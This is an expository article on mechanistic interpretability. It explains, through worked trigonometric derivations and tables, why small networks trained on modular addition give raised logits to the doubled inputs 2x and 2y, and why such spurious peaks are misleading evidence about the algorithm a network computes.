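# Spurious peaks in output logits as misleading evidence of what a neural network computes

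## What logits are and why researchers read algorithms from them

A neural network that chooses one answer from a fixed list first gives every candidate a raw score, called a logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities. Take a small network trained to add two whole numbers modulo 23, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 23. For the inputs 5 and 12, the correct answer, 17, gets the highest logit. But two wrong answers, 10 and 1, also get logits well above those of the other twenty. Ten is 5 + 5, and 1 is the remainder when 12 + 12 is divided by 23. An observer could easily conclude that the network also doubles each input, or even that it adds by doubling.

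That conclusion would be wrong. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives these scores for an idealised version of such a network, and both extra peaks come from the same arithmetic that produces 17. The general problem is what we can infer about a network's inner workings from the scores it gives to answers it does not choose. This problem belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

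### From input to logit

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, which multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function called the activation function. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of a neuron with inputs 2, −1 and 3 and weights −1.3, 0.6 and 0.4, whose weighted sum is −2.0. ReLU, the most common activation function in this literature, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it would turn −2.0 into 0. A squaring activation would turn −2.0 into 4. Without a nonlinear activation function like these, a network could compute only weighted sums of its inputs.

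The network in the example receives 5 as a one-hot input, a list of 23 numbers that are all zero except for a 1 in the place that stands for 5. The weighted sum inside a neuron is therefore that neuron's weight for 5 plus its weight for 12. Nothing in the input marks 5 as a neighbour of 6, so any order the numbers have inside the network comes from training. He et al. placed 512 neurons between the inputs and the 23 outputs. Each output adds up the 512 neuron values using a second set of weights, and the total is the logit for that answer.

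A function called softmax then converts logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. In the formula that He and colleagues derive, 17 has a logit of 10.5, the answers 10 and 1 have 4.75 each, and the other twenty have −1, all in a unit that grows with the network's weights. If the unit is 1, softmax gives 17 a probability of 99.3%, 10 and 1 about 0.3% each, and every other answer about 0.001%. If training doubles the unit, the probabilities of 10 and 1 each drop to roughly one in 100,000. The extra peaks therefore don't reduce accuracy, and although they are obvious in the logits, someone who looked only at probabilities might never notice them.

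Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to all 23 logits changes no probability. A logit of −1 therefore means nothing by itself, and a logit is a peak only relative to the logits around it. A *secondary peak* is a raised logit at any answer other than the correct one, whatever the cause. A *spurious peak* is a secondary peak that is a by-product of computing the correct answer, not the result of a separate computation. A *logit readout* is any inference from logits to a network's inner workings. Some readouts use the final output, while others, such as the logit lens and direct logit attribution, apply the output layer to a state or component inside the network.

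### Addition on a circle

*Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) explains modular addition with a clock face, on which five hours after 8 o'clock is 1 o'clock. For addition modulo 23, the clock has 23 marks. Adding 5 is a turn of 78 degrees and adding 12 is a turn of 188 degrees. Together they make a turn of 266 degrees, which leads from 0 to the mark for 17. Sums larger than 22 need no special rule, because a full turn ends where it started.

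Researchers took up this task largely because of a puzzle about training. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found in *Grokking* that small networks on such problems can memorise their training examples early but start to answer unseen ones correctly only much later. In their best-known run, on division modulo 97, the network reached close to perfect accuracy on the training examples within 1,000 steps but took nearly a million to do so on the held-out examples.

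Modular addition is also convenient for studying how a network works internally. The experiments run quickly on a single graphics processor, the correct answer to every possible input is known, and the one-hot symbols don't show how the numbers are related, so the network has to learn that structure. Pearce and colleagues call the task the fruit fly of grokking. Researchers still use it. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network built from cosines with random shifts gives the right sum with a probability that tends to 1 as neurons are added, and *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) finds similar cosine structure in generalised forms of the task.

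The cosines are what the trained networks contain. When He and colleagues plotted one neuron's 23 input weights in order, the points lay almost exactly on a curve of the form

cos(2πkj/23 + φ),

where j runs over the numbers from 0 to 22. The whole number k is the *frequency*: how many full cycles the curve makes between 0 and its return to 0. Its angular form is 2πk/23. The angle φ is the *phase*, and changing it slides the whole curve along the number circle without altering its shape. With 23 numbers there are only eleven distinct frequencies, 1 to 11, because at whole numbers a curve with 22 cycles looks just like a curve with one. Each of the 512 neurons settled on a single frequency, and between them they covered all eleven.

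One cosine cannot pick out an answer very well. Suppose the phase puts the top of each wave at 17, so that a wave of frequency k gives candidate j the score cos(2πk(17 − j)/23). At frequency 1 the wave is broad, and 16 and 18 score almost as high as 17. At frequency 3 the wave is narrower, but it has further crests at 2 and 9. What the waves have in common is 17, and adding them up brings that out:

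| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 3 | Sum of all eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 11.0 |
| 16 and 18 | 0.96 | 0.68 | −0.5 |
| 2 and 9 | −0.58 | 0.96 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 10 | −0.33 | 0.85 | −0.5 |

When all eleven frequencies have equal strength, every wrong answer has a logit of exactly −0.5, so there is no peak at 10 or at 1. This clean form of the circle picture explains how a network can get 17, but not why the trained network has two extra peaks. Something in the way real neurons produce the waves must cause them.

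### Reading an algorithm from the scores

Logits appeal to researchers because each one corresponds to a known answer. The logit for 10 is the network's score for the answer 10, whereas the value of neuron 212 has no obvious meaning. If the logits follow a recognisable pattern across all inputs, the pattern looks like a description of the procedure that produced them.

The best-known example comes from *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, a small relative of the networks behind language models, to add modulo 113. The network produces a logit for every candidate answer j to every pair of inputs x and y, about 1.4 million in all. The researchers approximated these logits with a weighted sum of five cosines of the form cos(2πk(x + y − j)/113), which accounted for 95% of the variation. Replacing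 the real logits with this approximation reduced the network's error on unseen pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

The fit is impressive, but on its own it supports only the claim that the logits look like a sum of cosines centred on the right answer. Any procedure that ends in such a sum would fit just as well. Nanda and colleagues used two further kinds of evidence to tie the pattern to the network's working. They examined the weights that lead from the neurons to the logits and found little besides a sine and a cosine at each of the five frequencies. They also deleted frequencies from the logits. Deleting any one of the five made the error much worse, while deleting everything except those five cut it by 70%.

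### From a peak to an algorithm

Researchers often substitute a weaker argument for all that work. They infer from a peak at answer A that the network computes A, and from this that it uses algorithm B. For example, suppose the logits for 5 + 12 peak at 10 and 1. On the circle, 1 is the same mark as 24, so researchers might conclude that the network computes 2x and 2y. Since 17 lies midway between 10 and 24, they might then conclude that the network adds by doubling both inputs and taking the midpoint.

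This explanation is false for the network that He and colleagues describe, although it is coherent and the midpoint rule always gives the right answer if one picks the correct one of the circle's two midpoints. Each step in the explanation depends on something that the peak does not establish.

A logit of 4.75 at 10 is notable because twenty other answers have logits of −1, and because the logits at 2x and 2y are also raised for other input pairs. A bump for one pair could be an accident of training.

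Concluding from a peak at 10 that the network computes 10 requires evidence that some part of the network produces the doubled value and that something downstream depends on it. The presence of the value is poor evidence, since 5 is an input and its double is recoverable from almost any internal state that still carries 5. Barez and colleagues make a related point about the research of the late 2010s, which produced a rich catalogue of information present in networks. They note that interpreters still have to consider carefully what they may conclude from presence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues in causal terms that anyone who claims a mechanism should name the variables involved and the interventions that would define the relation between them. A peak in the logits is a correlation between inputs and scores, observed without any intervention.

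The last step, to a particular algorithm, needs evidence against the rivals of B. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained networks on Boolean functions, which map true-or-false inputs to true-or-false outputs, and kept the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and several different algorithms passed the causal tests for matching the network. The result does not show that every larger network is equally ambiguous, but it does show that an intervention can succeed without identifying a single algorithm. A more useful test is one for which the candidate algorithms predict different results. For example, if the network took the midpoint of two doubled values, removing those values should destroy the answer 17, whereas if it adds directly, 17 should survive.

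### What else can raise a wrong answer

A secondary peak may have one of three causes, and they call for different conclusions.

A wrong answer's high logit may come from a competing computation, which is what the observer usually has in mind. Partway through training, the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied contained both memorised answers and a growing circuit for addition, and both affected its logits. If the memorised part raised the logit of a wrong answer, that logit would be evidence of a real second process.

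A peak in the logits may be a by-product. The frequency-3 wave in the table has three crests, so it raises 2 and 9 almost as high as 17, though nothing in it computes 2 or 9. The peaks at 10 and 1 are also by-products, but of a different feature of the network.

The method of measurement may also create or enlarge the peak. Suppose an analyst fixes x at 5 and, to reduce clutter, averages the logits over all 23 values of y. Under the formula of He and colleagues, the correct answer changes with y, so averaging spreads its high score evenly over all the answers, while the high score at 2x stays in place. The averaged plot shows 5.5 at 10, which is 2x, and −0.25 at every other answer. These values are accurate, but the averaging has removed any sign that the network adds x and y.

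All three can look alike in a plot, so researchers need experiments to tell them apart. The most direct is *ablation*, which means removing or overwriting part of a network to see what its behaviour depends on, as Nanda and colleagues did when they deleted frequencies. A *forward-pass control* leaves the network unchanged. It is an extra forward pass (one run from input to output) on inputs chosen so that the supposed computation cannot be taking place. For example, if a model appears to compare two possible answers to a puzzle, the analyst can run it on a text with no puzzle and apply the same readout. If the peak still appears, it needs another explanation.

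A *matched control* requires a second model that lacks the supposed mechanism but is otherwise the same as the one under study. Training one can take a lot of compute, and it is not always obvious which properties should match. But if the same peak appears in the second model at the same height, the mechanism is not needed to produce it.

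## Why a network that adds x and y also raises 2x and 2y

The extra peaks come from squaring a sum. Suppose a neuron adds a number A, which depends on x, to a number B, which depends on y, and then squares the total to get A² + B² + 2AB. The 2AB term depends on both inputs and produces the peak at x + y. A² depends only on x and produces the peak at 2x, and B² likewise produces the peak at 2y. The neuron cannot produce 2AB without the two squares, so all three peaks appear together. He and colleagues proved this for an idealised network in February 2026, using little beyond school trigonometry.

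### The idealised network

The network has two layers and no biases (constants that a neuron adds to its weighted sum), and it applies the same input weights to x and y. Each neuron squares θ(x) + θ(y), the sum of its weights for the two numbers, and multiplies the square by an output weight ξ(j) for each candidate answer j. He et al. trained their main network with ReLU but used squaring in the proof because it makes the algebra exact.

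Every neuron has a single frequency k. With ω for its angular form, 2πk/p, the neuron's weights are

θ(x) = α cos(ωx + φ) and ξ(j) = β cos(ωj + 2φ).

Here α and β are the heights of the input and output waves. The output phase, 2φ, is twice the input phase.

The proof also assumes what He and colleagues call full diversification. Each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies has exactly N neurons, and the product α²β has the same value, a, in every neuron. At each frequency, the phases φ are spread evenly enough around the circle that the cosines and sines of 2φ and 4φ average to zero. Three neurons per frequency, with phases of 0, 120 and 240 degrees, satisfy this condition, so 33 neurons would be enough for the 11 frequencies at p = 23.

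The paper's definition appears to contain two slips. It requires the exponential of a sum of phases to equal zero, which is impossible because an exponential is never zero; the proof needs the sum of the exponentials to be zero. The definition also gives a as αβ², but in the paper's notation α belongs to the input weights, which the network squares, so the product should be α²β. Neither slip affects the result.

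### What one neuron contributes

A neuron's output weights do not depend on the inputs, so each neuron always raises the same answers, and the inputs only change by how much. When α and β are 1, the output wave of a neuron with frequency 1 and phase 0 has its crest at 0, so the neuron raises 0 most, followed closely by 1 and 22, whatever the inputs are. For 5 + 12, the squared value inside this neuron is 0.62. For the same inputs, the squared value is 1.33 in a neuron whose output crest lies at 17 and 0 in one whose crest lies opposite 17 on the circle.

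The doubled phase is what makes this work. The squared value can be rewritten as

4 cos²(ω(x − y)/2) · cos²(ω(x + y)/2 + φ).

For a given x and y, the neurons that respond most strongly are those whose phase φ makes ω(x + y) + 2φ a whole number of turns. A neuron's output wave, cos(ωj + 2φ), peaks where ωj + 2φ is a whole number of turns. So the neurons that respond most strongly to 5 and 12 have output waves that peak at 17.

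He and colleagues describe this as majority voting. Most individual votes are wrong. For example, a neuron with its crest at 0 adds to the score of 0 even when the answer is 17. But the errors point in different directions around the circle, so adding up enough neurons cancels most of them.

### Squaring, then averaging over phases

With α and β still set to 1, the square of the neuron's input is

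cos²(ωx + φ) + cos²(ωy + φ) + 2 cos(ωx + φ) cos(ωy + φ).

The first two parts are the *self terms*, each of which depends on one input alone. The third is the *cross term*, which depends on both. Standard identities turn them into simple waves:

- self term of x: ½ + ½ cos(2ωx + 2φ)
- self term of y: ½ + ½ cos(2ωy + 2φ)
- cross term: cos(ω(x + y) + 2φ) + cos(ω(x − y))

Squaring any cosine doubles its angle, so squaring cos(ωx) produces a term with angle 2ωx, which is the position of the number 2x on the circle. This happens even though the network was not built or trained to double x.

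The next step is to multiply by the output weight, cos(ωj + 2φ). The product of two cosines is half the cosine of the difference between their angles plus half the cosine of the sum. For the first part of the cross term, this gives

½ cos(ω(x + y − j)) + ½ cos(ω(x + y + j) + 4φ).

The two copies of 2φ cancel in the difference, so every neuron of this frequency contributes the same wave, which peaks at j = x + y. In the sum, the two copies add up to 4φ, so the resulting wave has a different position in each neuron, and averaging over evenly spread phases removes it.

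The self term of x behaves in the same way. Its wave ½ cos(2ωx + 2φ) also contains 2φ, so the phase again cancels in the difference, leaving ¼ cos(ω(2x − j)). The parts of the square that have no phase, namely the two constants of ½ and cos(ω(x − y)), leave waves that still contain 2φ after the multiplication, and these average to zero. The average contribution of a neuron is therefore

½ cos(ω(x + y − j)) + ¼ cos(ω(2x − j)) + ¼ cos(ω(2y − j)).

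The wave for x + y has twice the weight of each of the others because of the 2 in 2AB. Voting cannot remove the extra peaks because it cancels only what varies with the phase, and the waves for 2x and 2y do not vary with it.

### Adding up the frequencies

The last step is to add up all the frequencies. As the table of cosines in the previous section showed for p = 23, waves of all eleven frequencies add up to 11 at their common crest and to −½ everywhere else. For any odd p the two values are (p − 1)/2 and −½. Applying this to each of the three waves, He and colleagues obtain their Proposition 4.2:

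logit of j = (aN/2) · [−1 + (p/2)·1(j = x + y) + (p/4)·1(j = 2x) + (p/4)·1(j = 2y)]

The symbol 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true modulo p and 0 if it is not. For p = 23, x = 5 and y = 12, in units of aN/2, the logits break down as follows:

| Candidate answer | From the cross term | From the self term of x | From the self term of y | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (x + y) | 11 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 10.5 |
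| 10 (2x) | −0.5 | 5.5 | −0.25 | 4.75 |
| 1 (2y) | −0.5 | −0.25 | 5.5 | 4.75 |
| Each of the other 20 | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −1 |

The table shows that the doubled inputs make the sum harder for the idealised network to find. The self terms slightly lower the peak at 17. If they could be deleted, 17 would have a logit of 11 and every other answer −0.5, so the gap between the correct answer and the next-highest answer would grow from 5.75 to 11.5.

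The network computes 2x only in the limited sense that the angle 2ωx appears in the algebra of every neuron. No neuron holds it separately from the sum, and no later step uses it to find the answer. He and colleagues call these parts of the formula noise terms and call the peaks spurious.

When the two inputs are equal, x + y, 2x and 2y are the same number and the three peaks merge. For 5 + 5, the answer 10 has a logit of 22 and every other answer has a logit of −1. This gap of 23 units is four times as large as the gap for different inputs. Because p is odd, the peaks merge only when the inputs are equal, so 23 of the 529 possible input pairs have a single peak and the other 506 have two spurious peaks as well. Someone who tested the network only on equal inputs would not see the spurious peaks.

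The same thing happens in other forms of addition. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* extends the proof to finite commutative groups with an odd number of elements. A commutative group is a set with an operation that behaves like addition, such as pairs of remainders, one modulo 3 and one modulo 5. The correct element again has a weight of 2 in the formula, and each input combined with itself has a weight of 1. The paper calls the extra answers ghost labels and the whole pattern a "flawed indicator". An indicator is a function that is 1 at the correct answer and 0 elsewhere.

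### How closely trained networks fit the assumptions

Real networks satisfy the assumptions only approximately. For example, the 512 neurons in He and colleagues' network cannot divide equally among eleven frequencies. But when the researchers plotted each neuron's output phase against twice its input phase, the points lay on a straight line. The relevant averages of cosines and sines within a frequency were also close to zero.

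*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) reports a similar result for another trained ReLU model with 512 neurons. The doubled-phase rule fitted one frequency's neurons with an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. The gaps between neighbouring phases averaged 0.054 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.049. Gaps that vary this much are typical of random phases, not of a regular grid, so the unwanted waves probably do not cancel completely. The remaining waves should still be small compared with the peaks. If the phases in the 23-number network were independent random draws, with about 46 neurons at each frequency, the remaining waves would typically change a logit by about 0.9 units, while the spurious peaks are 5.75 units above the other wrong answers.

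Training also tends to produce these conditions. In He and colleagues' analysis of early training from small weights, α and β grow at rates proportional to the cosine of the difference between 2φ and the output phase. They therefore grow fastest when the output phase equals 2φ, and training also moves the phases towards this alignment. The even spread of phases comes from random initial weights. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves that training shifts each neuron's input phase by an amount that does not depend on its starting value, so phases that start uniformly distributed stay that way.

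### Why a single frequency has no peak at 2x

At any one frequency, the three waves do not form three peaks. They add up to a single wave:

cos²(ω(x − y)/2) · cos(ω(x + y − j)) = ½ cos(ω(x + y − j)) + ¼ cos(ω(2x − j)) + ¼ cos(ω(2y − j))

Replacing cos²(ω(x − y)/2) with ½ + ½ cos(ω(x − y)) and multiplying out confirms this. The left-hand side is an ordinary cosine with a crest at x + y, multiplied by the *attenuation factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the difference between the inputs. For 5 + 12 at frequency 1, this factor is 0.33, so the wave has a third of its full height. The wave's value at 10 is −0.11, well below its value at 17, and nothing about its shape marks 10 as special.

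The peak at 10 appears only in the total, because the attenuation factor weakens some frequencies much more than others:

| Frequency | Attenuation factor | Full wave at 10 and 1 | Weakened wave at 10 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 7 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 9 | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| 1 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −0.11 |
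| 11 | 0.21 | −0.58 | −0.12 |
| 2 | 0.11 | −0.78 | −0.09 |
| 8 | 0.04 | −0.92 | −0.04 |
| 5 | 0.005 | −0.99 | −0.005 |
| Sum | 5.25 | −0.5 | 2.375 |

If every frequency had full strength, the positive and negative values at 10 would almost cancel, leaving −0.5, as at every other wrong answer. But the attenuation factor nearly removes the frequencies with large negative values at 10. Frequency 5 lowers the score of 10 by only 0.005 instead of 0.99, while frequency 10 keeps almost all of its height. The sum is therefore 2.375 instead of −0.5. A full wave equals two of the units used earlier, so doubling this sum gives the logit of 4.75 at 10. At the correct answer, the factors sum to 5.25, which gives the logit of 10.5.

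The numbers 2x and 2y lie x − y steps to either side of x + y, so the full wave's value at both is cos(ω(x − y)). The attenuation factor is ½ + ½ cos(ω(x − y)). So for a given pair of inputs, the higher a frequency's full wave is at 2x and 2y, the less that frequency is attenuated.

The two descriptions are mathematically identical, but writing the formula as three waves makes the network appear to compute three things, while writing it as one weakened wave makes it appear to compute x + y unevenly across frequencies. He and colleagues call the weakening factor this strategy's Achilles' heel, a term they take from an earlier paper on Pizza, a proposed algorithm for modular addition.

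### Separate weights for the two inputs

The extra peaks also depend on the choice to use the same weights for x and y. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, analysed a squared network in which each input has weights of its own. A neuron then has one phase φ₁ for x and another, φ₂, for y, and its output phase is φ₁ + φ₂. The cross term works as before, since its phase still cancels. But the self term of x now leaves

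¼ cos(ω(2x − j) + φ₁ − φ₂).

If φ₁ and φ₂ are independent and random, this wave has a different position in each neuron and averages out, as does the one for 2y. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) uses the same construction and argument. With random φ₁ and φ₂ and weights of the same size, the gap between the correct answer and the rest is 11.5 units, the same as in the shared-weight network with its self terms deleted.

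Gromov examined the logit of the answer 6 in networks that added modulo 97. In the trained network, the logit's Fourier transform contained only the pattern for inputs that add up to 6. A network that he constructed by formula with random phases also had weak peaks for inputs where 2x or 2y equals 6. Unlike the peaks at 10 and 1, these occur because a limited number of random phases fail to cancel completely, and they shrink as the network gets wider. With shared weights and the doubled output phase, adding neurons does not shrink the spurious peaks, which remain half as high as the correct one.

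Separate weights also help explain the doubled phase, which might look like further evidence of doubling. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) studied networks with the largest possible gap between the correct answer and its best rival for a given overall size of the weights, measured by a particular norm. They proved that if such a network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons, which is 88 for p = 23, every neuron has a single frequency and every frequency occurs. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates the theorem with its condition that the two input phases add up to the output phase. When both inputs share their weights, both input phases are φ, so the doubled phase 2φ is a special case of the ordinary rule for addition.

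### Why probabilities hide the peaks

The gap between the correct answer and a spurious peak is aNp/8. Softmax turns this gap into a ratio: 10 is e^(−aNp/8) times as probable as 17. Since a grows as the weights grow, the spurious peaks fade quickly from the probabilities. For 5 + 12, the formula gives:

| Value of aN/2 | Gap aNp/8 | Probability of 17 | Probability of 10, and of 1 | Probability of each other answer |
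|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.15 | 27.5% | 8.7% | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 2.88 | 85.0% | 4.8% | 0.27% |
| 1 | 5.75 | 99.3% | 0.32% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 11.5 | 99.998% | 0.001% | 0.00000001% |

While the weights are small, the peaks are plain in the probabilities too.

He and colleagues give a general bound. Up to a factor of two, which does not matter for their conclusion, the total probability of all wrong answers is at most

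(p − 1) / (e^(aNp/8) + p − 1).

When aN/2 is 1, the bound is 6.5%, ten times the true figure of 0.65%, because it counts the logits of all 22 wrong answers as being as high as the spurious peaks. The bound still shows that the network can become as accurate as one likes. To bring the error below ε, a only has to grow in proportion to log(p/ε)/(Np).

Increasing a multiplies every raw logit by the same factor, so the spurious peaks always stand half as high above the other wrong answers as the correct peak does. Further training also puts little pressure on the network to flatten them, because the loss depends on the probability of the correct answer. Once 10 has a probability of one in 100,000, lowering its logit further barely reduces the loss. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* analyses a second stage of training in which the waves keep their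 shape while their scale grows with the logarithm of training time. In that model, the logit peaks at 10 and 1 are taller late in training than earlier, even though the network has become less likely to give either answer.

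## How the peaks change with the activation function and the number of frequencies

The spurious peaks at 2x and 2y are half as high as the correct peak because the idealised network squares its weighted sums. The network that He and colleagues trained used ReLU, for which the same assumptions give peaks about one third as high as the correct one. Both figures assume that every frequency is present at equal strength. Many trained networks use only a handful of frequencies, which also raises the logits of other wrong answers.

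### ReLU lowers the peaks from a half to a third

ReLU is the sum of two simpler functions, z/2 and |z|/2. When z is positive they add up to z, and when z is negative they cancel. The weighted sum inside a neuron of frequency k is

cos(ωx + φ) + cos(ωy + φ) = 2 cos(ω(x − y)/2) · cos(ω(x + y)/2 + φ).

As with the square, the next step is to multiply by the output weight, cos(ωj + 2φ), and average over evenly spread phases. The z/2 half leaves only waves that contain φ or 3φ, so it averages to zero, as He and colleagues point out in a footnote. The |z|/2 half contains the factor |cos(ω(x + y)/2 + φ)|. An absolute cosine repeats every half turn, so its main wave has double the angle:

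|cos u| = 2/π + (4/3π) cos 2u − (4/15π) cos 4u + …

The cos 2u term contains 2φ, which cancels the 2φ in the output weight. Nothing else survives the averaging, and the average contribution of a neuron is

(2/3π) · |cos(ω(x − y)/2)| · cos(ω(x + y − j)).

*Modular addition without black-boxes* derives the same wave as an integral over phases. In a trained transformer with four main frequencies, the sum over neurons differed from the integral by 3% to 5% of the integral's average size. ReLU needs a more even spread of phases than the square activation does. Phases of 0, 120 and 240 degrees are enough for the square, but they leave ReLU's 3φ wave in place because tripling each one gives a whole number of turns.

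The attenuation factor is now |cos(ω(x − y)/2)|, the square root of the factor for the squared activation. For 5 + 12, frequency 1 keeps 0.58 of its height instead of 0.33, and frequency 5 keeps 0.07 instead of 0.005. The frequencies are less unequal, so the peaks caused by the inequality should be lower.

How much lower is a matter of adding up the frequencies. The calculation that follows is not a published result, and it assumes single-cosine neurons, shared input weights, perfectly spread phases and equal strength at all frequencies. Applying the series for |cos u| to the attenuation factor gives

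|cos(ω(x − y)/2)| = (2/π) · [1 + ⅔ cos(ω(x − y)) − (2/15) cos(2ω(x − y)) + …].

Multiplying this by cos(ω(x + y − j)) splits each cosine in the brackets into two waves, one on either side of x + y:

(2/π) · [cos(ω(x + y − j)) + ⅓ cos(ω(2x − j)) + ⅓ cos(ω(2y − j)) − (1/15) cos(ω(3x − y − j)) − (1/15) cos(ω(3y − x − j)) + …]

As with the square, adding up all the frequencies turns each wave into a spike on top of a constant offset. The spikes at 2x and 2y are one third as high as the one at x + y. There are also small dips, one fifteenth as deep, at 3x − y and 3y − x. For 5 + 12 modulo 23, with each frequency's full wave given a height of 1, the sums are:

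| Candidate answer | Squared activation | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 17 (x + y) | 5.25 | 6.83 |
| 10 and 1 (2x and 2y) | 2.38 | 1.93 |
| 3 and 8 (3x − y and 3y − x) | −0.50 | −0.98 |
| 19 and 15 (4x − 2y and 4y − 2x) | −0.50 | −0.30 |
| Each of the other 16 | −0.50 | −0.61 to −0.43 |

The ratios of a half and a third are measured from the offset of −0.5. Under ReLU, the logit at 17 is 7.33 above the offset and the logit at 10 is 2.43 above it. A steeper activation makes the spurious peaks higher. If the neurons raised their sums to the fourth power, the same calculation would give peaks of two thirds at 2x and 2y, and the dips at 3x − y and 3y − x would become peaks of one sixth.

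The heatmap of logits that He and colleagues published is for the squared activation, with boxes around the cells where their formula predicts higher values. Testing the figure of one third would require the same plot from their ReLU network.

### Where trained ReLU networks depart from the calculation

In a ReLU network, the neurons are not perfect cosines. He et al. initialized each ReLU neuron with a single frequency and found that training added small amounts of other frequencies, mostly low multiples of the first. They show that, for a large modulus, training pushes a neuron towards the r-th multiple at most on the order of 1/r² as strongly as towards the main frequency. These extra frequencies would change the peak heights slightly. In the transformers of *Modular addition without black-boxes*, a weaker second frequency in each neuron also partly offsets the peaks at 2x and 2y.

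*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) describes networks that differ more. They add modulo 97 with 256 ReLU neurons, and their input weights are close to square waves, with most weights near one of two values and intermediate values only where the sign changes. The figure of one third does not apply to these networks. They also have separate weights for x and y, which should remove the peaks at 2x and 2y in any case.

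With separate weights and random phases φ₁ and φ₂, the attenuation factor for ReLU is |cos((ω(x − y) + φ₁ − φ₂)/2)|. It varies between neurons, but its average is 2/π for all inputs, so both the peaks and the dips disappear. The average contribution to the correct answer should then be 2/π times 2/(3π), or 0.1351, and Swaroop obtains exactly this value for networks built from cosines by formula. The ReLU proof in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* also relies on the two phases being independent.

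The averaging takes more neurons with ReLU than with the square activation. When Swaroop tested the constructed cosine networks at several widths, accuracy with 64 neurons was 37% for ReLU and 96% for the square, and with 512 neurons both were above 99.9%. A narrow ReLU network can therefore have many wrong answers with raised logits only because the cancellation is incomplete.

### Few frequencies produce side lobes

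A *side lobe* is a secondary peak at a fixed distance from the correct answer, caused by using only a few frequencies. It needs no self terms and no attenuation. Suppose a network that adds modulo 23 uses only frequencies 1 and 5, at equal strength, and both waves have a crest at the correct answer. The scores then depend only on the distance from that answer:

| Distance from the correct answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Sum |
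|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 0.85 | −0.92 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 0.68 | −0.58 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 1.06 |
| 6 | −0.07 | −0.33 | −0.40 |

No answer further away scores above 0.19. The neighbours of the correct answer score 1.17 because the frequency-1 wave is broad. The answers four steps away score 1.14 because the frequency-5 wave peaks again between four and five steps away, where the frequency-1 wave is still positive. For 5 + 12, the side lobes are at 13, 16, 18 and 21.

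The positions of the side lobes depend only on the sum of the inputs. The pair 0 + 17 also has the answer 17, so its side lobes are again at 16, 18, 13 and 21, whereas peaks at 2x and 2y would move from 10 and 1 to 0 and 11. A single input pair may not be enough to distinguish the two kinds of peak. For 8 + 9, the doubled inputs are 16 and 18, which are also the positions of the nearest side lobes.

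If the two inputs share their weights, attenuation makes the strength of each frequency depend on the inputs, so the heights of the side lobes are no longer fixed. For 5 + 12, attenuation almost removes frequency 5 from a squared network, leaving nearly a pure frequency-1 wave. The scores of 16 and 18 rise to 95% of the correct answer's score, and the lobes at 13 and 21 disappear.

The choice of frequencies matters as well as their number. Modulo 23, frequencies 1 and 2 would give the neighbours of the correct answer a score of 1.82 out of 2. Frequencies 1 and 5 give a highest wrong score of 1.17, the lowest possible for any pair. Training seems to favour better combinations. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compared 100,000 training runs modulo 91 and found that networks with frequency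 2 were less likely to have frequency 1 or 4 as well. They attribute this to frequencies related by a factor of two raising the scores of the same wrong answers.

### How many frequencies are enough

McCracken and colleagues also estimated how quickly wrong answers lose ground as frequencies are added. They model the logit of answer j as a sum of m cosines,

cos(2πk₁(j − x − y)/p) + … + cos(2πkₘ(j − x − y)/p),

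with equal heights and randomly chosen frequencies. The correct answer scores m. Their theorem states that, with probability at least ρ, every wrong answer scores at least δm less than that if

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

Here δ is the required gap as a fraction of the correct score. With δ at about 0.156 and ρ at one half, the condition reduces to m > ln p. A network that adds modulo 113 would need five frequencies, the number Nanda and colleagues found in theirs. McCracken and colleagues conclude from the theorem that on the order of log p frequencies are enough. The gap then also grows like log p, so after softmax the probability of wrong answers shrinks as a power of p.

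The guaranteed gap may be too small to make the correct answer probable. Five cosines of height 1 guarantee a gap of only 0.78, at which a wrong answer could still be 46% as probable as the correct one. Larger weights would multiply the gap, but the model fixes the height of each cosine at 1. The combined probability of the p − 1 wrong answers also matters. If the gap is c ln p, each wrong answer has a probability of at most p⁻ᶜ, but their total is guaranteed to shrink as p grows only if c is greater than 1.

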